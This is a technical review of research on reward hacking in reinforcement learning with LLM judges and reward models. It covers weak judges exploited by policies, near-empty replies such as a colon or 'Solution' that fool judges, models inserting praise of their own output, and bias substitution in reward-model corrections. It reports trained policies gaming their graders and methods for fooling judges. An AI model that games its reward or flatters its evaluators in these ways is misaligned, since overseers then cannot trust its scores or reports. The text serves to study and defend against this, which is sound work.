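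One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Both judges had to write an explanation before each verdict. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), not used in training, checked the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in each field.

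Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the policy had just started to get credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. The ranges for the strong judge cover the whole run.

| Judge in training | Medical: new credits that were wrong | Science: new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

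These rates are far above the judges' ordinary error rates. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria in the static test, but at least 39% of its new credits during training were wrong. Part of the gap comes from the measure, because verdicts that change between checkpoints tend to concern borderline criteria, where mistakes are common. As real progress slows, these changes make up more of the new credits, so the upward trend could overstate how quickly the hacking grew.

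But an outside test suggests the damage was real. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much.

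The judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, merely implied a required statement, or was on the right topic without making the right claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They let the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four runs it tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, it stopped improving around the time the panel's scores did, while the training reward kept rising.

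Even a perfect judge can only enforce what the rubric contains. When the panel of three models used the rubric to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

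About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the positive criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the negative ones. Shifting weight towards the negative criteria would probably achieve little unless they also caught more of the errors. If both kinds had equal weight, the same changes would still raise the reward by about 6.5 points, because scores on the negative criteria fell only slightly despite the decline that the panel saw.

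gpt-oss-120b held up reasonably well in the medical comparison, although an 8-billion-parameter policy had thoroughly fooled it in the Meta and Yale study. A judge may be harder to fool when it scores specific criteria than when it gives an overall score. The medical comparison also ran for only 450 steps, whereas the Meta and Yale policies took at least 700 to learn their trick, so shorter training could explain part of the difference.

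### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A written assessment lets researchers check why a judge preferred an answer. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this by measuring rationale consistency, the average share of experts' reasons that the judge also gives. They take experts' comparisons of two answers and break each explanation into separate reasons, usually three to seven. The judge lists its five main reasons, and another model matches the two lists one to one.

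One example is a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the answer that the expert preferred. o3's reasoning included a character count and identified that the other answer left out the product's name, and it matched three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini's reasoning matched none of them and instead credited the better answer for its emoji and for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters.

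Of the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts would give the same reasons. The format also limits the score, since a judge that gives five reasons can match at most five of an expert's seven.

A related test suggests that models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning much more often when judging than when solving problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found correct preferences with flawed critiques at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason. When models solved mathematics problems, correct answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare. This difference is roughly what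 one would expect, because a random guess between two responses is right half the time but almost never gives the answer to a competition problem. A reward for correct verdicts, like DeepSeek-GRM's, is therefore a far weaker check on reasoning than a reward for correct answers in mathematics.

Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the usual reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons,

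$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k$$

where $n$ is the number of expert reasons. The sum runs over the positions $k$ in the judge's list that hold a matched reason, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match two of them, a correct verdict earns $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. With the same two matches in fourth and fifth place it earns 0.16, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

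Training on correct verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency, which ended at 25%, compared with 37% under the combined reward. The combined reward also improved accuracy, by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 points on JudgeBench. A policy trained with the new judge did 7% better on Arena-Hard's creative-writing tasks. That result would be more convincing on another benchmark, because the Llama policy scored well on this one by refusing to write anything.

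Such measures can't show that a judge bases its verdict on the reasons it writes down, because they only compare those reasons with an expert's. A judge could learn to produce the expected list without using it to reach a verdict.

### Credit for near-empty replies

Generative judges can also accept stock text in place of an answer, much as a process reward model gave full marks to a stock sentence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given a reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of introduction, such as the word "Solution", and the judge kept accepting them.

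They then tested judges with ten such replies, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions, three of them mathematical. The table shows how often each judge accepted a reply with no content.

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
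| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Same, plus 20,000 opening sentences marked wrong | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, because on normal answers Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human ones almost as well as GPT-4o's did (0.88 versus 0.90, corrected for chance agreement).

The last row shows the repaired judge. For the repair, Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. The repaired judge still agreed with people at 0.90. However, ordinary fine-tuning on graded answers had already produced most of the improvement, bringing the average down from 12.6% to 1.1%. The test phrases were also fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training could learn others, for instance at the end of an answer instead of the beginning.

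Asking for written reasoning was an unreliable defence. When the judges reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Hiding the question worked better, especially in mathematics. On GSM8K, the larger model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because the judge had been checking whether the reference answered the question rather than assessing the reply. On one of the two sets of general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9%, but on the other it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Outside mathematics, the judge also often needs the question to assess the answer.

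A weakness like this may explain an odd result from Aggarwal and colleagues. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are expressions such as matrices, using three different checkers to compare its answers with the reference. The policy's average score over several benchmarks was 13.3 before training. It rose to 31.8 with gpt-oss-120b as the checker and to 16.3 with a rule-based program, but fell to 9.5 with a small fine-tuned model called general-verifier. General-verifier had agreed with people on 83% of a set of difficult cases, far more than the program had, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues it accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems. It is speculation that the policy learned to exploit this, but its benchmark scores look like those of a policy that no longer attempted the problems, with its AIME 2024 score falling from 12.5% to 0.4%.

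Judges have improved since then, but they can still be fooled. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, cites work in which simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that give a verdict without writing anything stayed robust. Attackers who searched a judge's own likely outputs for useful tokens pushed false acceptances above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic additions to an answer, the rates were 27.5–58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

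Adding more judges helps less than one would hope because their mistakes are correlated. The same review reports that nine frontier judges are about as informative as two independent ones. The formula for scorers with shared errors gives an average correlation of about 0.44 between their mistakes.

### Praise written for the judge

A generative judge reads an answer as language, so the answer can contain claims about its own quality. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that its model, which simulates the software environments in which agents work, learned to make such claims during training. The model was supposed to predict what a terminal or website would return, but it also inserted remarks that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

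They responded in three ways. A program removes everything except the prediction itself, so praise in the model's reasoning never reaches the judge. The judge's instructions require an exact match for any content with only one correct form. For some of the data, the reward combines a rule-based check with the judge's five scores in a ratio of one to nine.

That last check carries fairly little weight. Failing it would lower the score by 2.5 points on the 25-point scale. Raising one of the judge's five scores by one level adds 0.9, so flattery that raises three of them by a level would more than offset a wrong prediction. The other two measures probably provide much of the protection.

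In training runs for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the agent learned a similar trick, filling its actions with increasingly complicated code that confused the judge, until the developers added a check on style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes another, in which an automatic prompt optimiser identified the terms the judge favoured and used them in every explanation. The judge in that project had agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

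### What the reasoning costs

The reasoning judges in the Meta and Yale study wrote an average of 982 tokens for each answer they scored. The policies' answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so judging took about as much hardware as training. A full run used 32 A100 processors for the policy and another 32 for the judge for about 120 hours, or about 3,840 processor-hours of judging per policy.

Preparing a reasoning judge also took more compute. Based on the published times, a score-only judge needed roughly 80 to 160 processor-hours of fine-tuning, while a reasoning judge needed about 160 to 240, plus 640 to 1,280 for reinforcement learning. The gold judge also had to write out its reasoning for 164,000 examples first. Judging in pairs made policy training about six times slower again.

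Shortening the reasoning saves most of the extra computation but loses much of the benefit. Policies trained with judges that wrote 200 tokens scored lower with the gold judge, and policies trained with judges that wrote 43 tokens exploited them badly. Sampling more judgments per answer brings diminishing gains. DeepSeek-GRM's average score rose from 67.9 with one judgment to 70.6 with eight, but only to 71.0 with 32.

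For open-ended tasks, judges that write out their reasoning cost more, but they agree better with a strong judge, and policies trained against them take longer to go visibly wrong. Policies can still hack these judges, and the written reasoning can make the hacking harder to notice. For mathematics, the evidence in favour of these judges is weaker than their popularity suggests. DeepSeek's own scalar model was better at recognising correct answers, and RLLM's advantage came with a much larger judge.

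It costs less to keep the expensive judges out of the reward and use them only for inspection. The policy then gets no reward for scoring well with them. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel this way, running it on answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps. These judges can still miss the same errors as the training judge, so a person should also read a few dozen of the answers. The researchers in the Meta and Yale experiment found out what their best-scoring policy was doing by reading its answers.

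## Why removing one bias can strengthen another

When a policy's answers show a habit that the scorer rewards, such as padding, correcting the scorer for that habit can also affect other features of the answers, because these features tend to go together. A longer answer has more room for caveats, for example, so a penalty on length also favours answers that leave caveats out.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several such biases in current reward models and removed some of them. A companion paper, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), explains how correcting one bias can strengthen another. Its examples of corrections that can fail include the method from the first paper.

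### Biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested three recent Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, smaller model built on DeBERTa. The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

To measure length bias, they collected a correct solution of about 170 words and a wrong one of about 180 words for each GSM8K problem. A language model then rewrote the correct solution at about 480 words. To measure the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to questions from four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one, and how many points its accuracy fell with the hedge. The repair is described below.

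| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after repair | Cost of hedging | Cost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

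The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, and mostly picked the longer one when the lengths differed. The four newer models had the opposite bias and lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which the developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The rewriting model may also have introduced mistakes into some of the long solutions, which would justify part of the penalty.

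The newer models do not penalise length in every set of answers, though. On RewardBench 2, their scores rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). Among 64 solutions that a small Llama model generated for the same GSM8K problem, the correlation was close to zero for all four. So the same scorer can appear to favour length, penalise it or be unaffected by it, depending on the answers tested.

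Hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In the example of Jeff's walk, a scorer might prefer "The answer is 15" to a hesitant 30. The penalty for hedging often pushed a correct answer below a wrong one, though some penalty for needless hedging would be reasonable between two correct answers. When choosing between direct and hedged versions of the same wrong answer, the models preferred the direct one more often in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

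All five models were sensitive to the order of the options in a question. When the options appeared as a list in running text, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On MMLU's general-knowledge questions, the difference was only 2 points.

Fein and colleagues measured style last. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability per byte that the model assigned to an answer, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the answer reads unusually like that model's writing. These values correlated weakly with the reward, at about 0.1 on average, but some correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4.

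All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This could partly be a preference for quality, since the test did not hold quality constant. The results give little support to the idea that a reward model favours the model it was built from. Scores from the reward model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with similarity to that model's style and 0.17 with similarity to Llama 3.1 8B's.

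### Removing a direction from the scorer

The repair assumes that a simple property, such as hedging, corresponds to a single direction in the scorer's internal representation. To find that direction, Fein and colleagues take pairs of texts that differ only in the property, such as the same answer with and without the hedge. They run the scorer on each text and record the last layer's activity at the final token as a vector $\mathbf{h}$. They then average the vectors separately for texts with the property and those without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length one to get the direction $\mathbf{p}$.

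When the scorer grades a new answer, the program removes the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{p}$,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

and passes the result to the reward head as usual. With $\alpha = 1$, the removal is complete. For a linear head with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{p})$$

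so the change depends on how much of the property the answer has and how much the head cares about it. Suppose the hesitant 30 scores 0.4 and the confident 15 scores 1.0. If the hesitant answer has a component of 2 along the hedging direction, the confident one has none, and the head's weight on that direction is −0.5, then removing the direction raises the hesitant answer to 1.4 and leaves the confident one at 1.0. (All these numbers are invented.)

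The method needs a few hundred labelled examples and no retraining. To correct several biases together, the program first makes their directions perpendicular, so that it doesn't remove the same component twice.

### What the repair fixed

The repair nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging. It also recovered much of the accuracy that three of the newer models had lost on long solutions, but only about 2 of the 7.5 points that the Llama-based Skywork model had lost. Accuracy on short solutions changed by less than one point for all four. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on long solutions fell to about chance, because its apparent skill there had been a preference for length.

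After the repair, the scorers' preference for hedged answers also depended more on whether they had ranked the answers correctly. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, the Llama-based Skywork model originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one 99% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 87% when it had not. After the repair, those rates fell to 74% and 23%. The gap was much smaller in multiple-choice mathematics, where the rates fell from 100% in both cases to 60% and 51%.

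The position repair considerably reduced the variation across the four answer positions for DeBERTa but did nothing for the Llama-based Skywork model. Together, the position, length and hedging repairs lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because it is within a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous, since 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

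In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, the length repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models each changed by at most 0.2 points, which is unsurprising because their scores had barely depended on length among ordinary solutions.

The strength of the repair also matters. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the scorer's preference for high confidence correlated with the answer being right. For the AllenAI model, the correlation was 0.27 before the repair, 0.33 at half strength and 0.10 at full strength. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based scorer, full strength worked best of the settings tried and doubled the correlation.

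### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, here a preference for answers that agree with the user, was hard to remove this way. On questions they could otherwise answer, the scorers preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this in many cases, but it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based scorer on BIG-Bench, a varied collection of tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 57% to 17%.

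A further experiment suggests why. Using the newer scorers' representations, a linear classifier could separate long from short solutions almost perfectly but could barely distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. These scorers seem to represent both as agreement, so there is no single direction whose removal would eliminate only the harmful kind.

Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' styles as too complex for this method, but their evidence for that is weaker. After they removed one direction, a classifier could barely detect style, which is similar to the result for length.

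### How a corrected bias moves

An example with two features shows how successfully correcting one bias can make another worse. The features are an answer's length and its expressed confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the policy's average. We assume both are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more caveats. The scorer gives length a weight of 0.5 and confidence a weight of 0.3, although neither feature is related to quality.

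For normally distributed features and a linear score, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has shifted averages but the same spread and correlations. With $\Sigma$ as the matrix of correlations and $c$ as the vector of weights, the shift is $\Sigma c/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 \\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

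Training makes the answers 0.35 standard deviations longer but hardly changes their confidence. The scorer rewards confidence, but its reward for length offsets this because longer answers tend to be less confident.

Now remove the length weight:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.15 \\ 0.30 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correction stops the answers from growing, but confidence now rises by 0.30 instead of 0.05. The weight on confidence hasn't changed, but the length bias had previously limited the increase.

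Length also falls below its starting value, because confident answers tend to be short. Keeping length constant would require a length weight of 0.15, and confidence would still rise by 0.225. Removing both weights stops both shifts, but it can let a third feature rise in the same way.

Removing the length weight can also change average quality. If longer answers in this policy's output are slightly better, with a correlation of 0.2 between length and quality, average quality falls by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ standard deviations. It rises by the same amount if the correlation is −0.2.

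### What an audit cannot tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their general version, a developer first estimates how much the score depends on each listed feature, using a fixed set of audit data. With $\Phi$ as the vector of features and $\tilde R$ as the score, the estimates are the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi \tilde R]$$

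The simplest correction subtracts feature $i$'s contribution, giving a new score $\tilde R - g_i\phi_i$. On the audit data, the new score's coefficient for that feature is exactly zero and the other coefficients are unchanged, so the correction is certain to pass the audit. But a policy trained on the new score produces different answers from the audit's, and the correlations among those answers determine what happens to the other features.

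Lamparth and colleagues describe the result by the change in average true quality and the change in each of the other spurious features. They prove that no measurement on the audit data can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a failed one, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. For the proof, they construct four starting policies with the same audit data, scorer and correction. The table gives the results at $\beta = 1$, with a weight of 1 on length, confidence and quality.

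| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

These correlations describe each starting policy's answers. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data, so every benchmark score is the same in all four cases.

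The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another spurious feature. In the third row, the correction leaves the policy's confidence closer to its original level than it would otherwise have been. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise instead, so the proof also covers this more worrying case.

The theorem requires audit data from a source other than the starting policy, which is normal for public benchmarks. If the data come from that policy, a developer can estimate the effect of training in advance, for example with the covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

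Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average lead of preferred answers over rejected ones from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by 0.1 points. With a fixed KL penalty, dividing every score by four has the same effect as making the penalty four times as strong. A policy trained with the edited reward model could therefore look less biased partly because it had moved less from its starting point. GRPO would largely undo the rescaling because it divides by the spread of the scores.

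### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO on general instructions, using the Llama-based Skywork scorer from the bias measurements. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the score for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
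|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell by 15 points. Neither multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU nor a measure of sycophancy changed. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

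The scorer's preferences fit the explanation, because it penalised hedging heavily in the bias measurements, yet confidence did not rise until the developers penalised length, as in the two-feature example. But the rise in confidence was small and the loss of accuracy was large, and the experiment does not establish that one caused the other. Shorter answers may have left the policy less room to recall the relevant facts, in which case the length penalty was an overcorrection that reduced accuracy as a side effect. Repeating the run with the hedging direction removed from the scorer would help separate these explanations. If accuracy still fell, the scorer's preference for confidence could not be the main cause.

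Length can also be correlated with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. Penalising length on such questions might therefore encourage sycophancy, though it did not measurably do so in the training experiment.

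### Thirty published corrections

A correction published by Huang and colleagues in 2025 fits a curve of score against length across all questions and subtracts it from the scores. In a best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correlation between score and length, averaged over the five scorers, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. This correlation pools answers to different questions, but best-of-N chooses among answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, all four newer scorers ended up favouring shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

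On GSM8K, the same correction made the newer scorers favour longer solutions, and the AllenAI scorer's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The direction-removal repair avoided that loss, but on AlpacaEval the answers chosen by the repaired AllenAI scorer won only 46% of comparisons against those chosen by the unrepaired version. For each of the other four scorers, the repaired version's answers won more than half.

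Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, including both of these methods. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured a policy's answers and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true quality. None measured confidence in a trained policy's answers.

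The survey shows how these corrections were tested, and most of them may well have worked. It is also a reason for caution about methods tested mainly on fixed pairs, such as DynaCF. Methods that address several features at once, as PRISM and DynaCF do, leave fewer features for a bias to shift to, but a policy can still exploit one that the method missed.

### How to test a correction

The recommended test is to use each scorer, original and corrected, separately for best-of-N or a short training run and compare the resulting answers. The comparison should cover true quality and features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. That half of the theory follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by the same quantities.

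They also advise developers to repeat the test with starting policies from at least two model families, because the same correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another. Where possible, developers should fit the correction on different audit data, for example once with human labels and once with labels from a language model. Developers should report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, and measure true quality with a judge that does not share the scorer's criteria.

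If quality falls, the next step is to try the correction at partial strength. If a lower setting improves quality, the full correction overshot. If no setting helps, the feature probably carried useful information that the correction removed. The AllenAI model's confidence scores were best at half strength, which looks like overshooting, although that test used fixed answers.

A test of average shifts misses a change that strongly affects a few answers but leaves the average unchanged. Developers must also decide in advance which features are spurious, which is difficult for length because it is partly informative. If they class length as relevant to quality, the test won't count a shift towards longer answers as substitution. A clean result applies only to the features they listed.

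### Consequences for graders of reasoning

When mathematics problems have known answers, the hardest quantity in this test becomes easy to measure. A developer can select solutions with the original scorer and again with the corrected one, then count how many in each set are right. This comparison was enough to reveal the 3.6-point loss on GSM8K.

However, the check has to resemble the task. In the training experiment, MMLU would have made the length penalty look harmless, because its four-option questions did not reveal the damage that free-form questions did. A grader of written solutions needs to be tested on solutions the policy writes.

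Correcting for length needs particular care in reasoning because hard problems often need more steps than easy ones. A correction fitted across all problems can wrongly treat this difference as a bias, and a length penalty can remove working that the policy needs. In the run by Lee and colleagues, which used no learned scorer, training collapsed with even a very small length penalty on wrong answers.

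Checking final answers against known ones also misses part of the problem. After a length correction, a policy might omit justifications or stop checking its work while still reaching the right answer on most problems. The list of features to track should therefore include the number of steps, explicit checks and expressions of doubt. These are easy to count, but a person or an automated checker has to examine the argument itself to decide whether a missing step mattered.

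## Tying the score to proof checking and other outside evidence

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Someone could solve the problem about Jeff's walk by multiplying 3 by 5 and then doubling the result because the question contains two numbers. This solution would get full marks because its answer, 30, matches the key. Training on final answers therefore rewards lucky guesses and remembered answers as much as valid derivations. To avoid this, researchers have tried to tie the score to other evidence, such as expert grades, machine-checked proofs and audits.

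### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on final answers. Four annotators sorted 131 cases of unsound reasoning into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. In other cases the model generalised from a few examples, assumed something it had not proved, or made errors that happened not to affect the answer.

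Twenty-one cases were "miracle steps", in which the correct result appears without a derivation. In one, the problem asked for every pair of functions satisfying an equation. After two failed guesses, the model switched to the correct pair without giving a reason, tested it only for $n = 1$, and declared it the only solution.

To test whether the model already had access to such answers, Mang and colleagues made it answer without any working and checked its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Answers to AIME problems range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. Memory from pretraining is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is only correlational.

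Their remedy is a rubric for each problem, much like the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied on medical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the rubric, and a 4-billion-parameter judge uses it to analyse a solution and score it from 0 to 10. The reasoning was unsound in 98.2% of the solutions scored 0 and still in 17.6% of those scored 10.

Mang and colleagues then trained two 4-billion-parameter policies for 200 steps each, one on final answers and one on rubric scores. They gave each policy 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem. The policy trained on final answers produced at least one correct answer for 57.9% of the problems, but at least one with sound reasoning for only 26.7%. The policy trained on rubric scores reached 83.9% and 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50.

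Gemini generated the rubrics, produced the judge's training scores and classified which reasoning was sound. Human checks found that its classifications did not favour the rubric-trained policy. However, a problem counts as solved if any of 1,024 attempts succeeds, so the result is sensitive to mistaken approvals. If a problem had 20 flawed solutions with the right answer, and Gemini had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each, it would approve at least one 88% of the time. The figures for sound reasoning may therefore be too high for both policies.

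### A judge whose criticisms are checked

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the judge has to assess the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof verifier, a generative judge that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored proofs for the first round of training. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, a properly formatted assessment earns

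$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward, like the one for DeepSeek-GRM, does not depend on the written criticism. A verifier could correctly give the 15-mile solution to Jeff's problem a score of 0 for the false reason that "3 × 5 is not 15" and still get the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier on experts' grades of the verifier's assessments. It checks whether the faults listed in an assessment exist and justify the score. The researchers multiplied $R_{\text{score}}$ by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier gets little reward for a correct score based on invented faults. The average quality of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these quality figures, and its scores were also part of the reward, so some of the rise could be overoptimisation.

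The verifier then supplied the reward for training a policy to write proofs. The policy also had to assess its own work. With $s$ now standing for the verifier's score and $s'$ for the policy's own, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table assumes that the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
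|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The policy gets a higher reward for reporting a fault than for omitting it, but only if the verifier has also found the fault. If the verifier missed a fatal flaw, reporting it lowers the policy's reward from 1.00 to 0.76. The self-assessment can therefore end up missing the same faults as the verifier.

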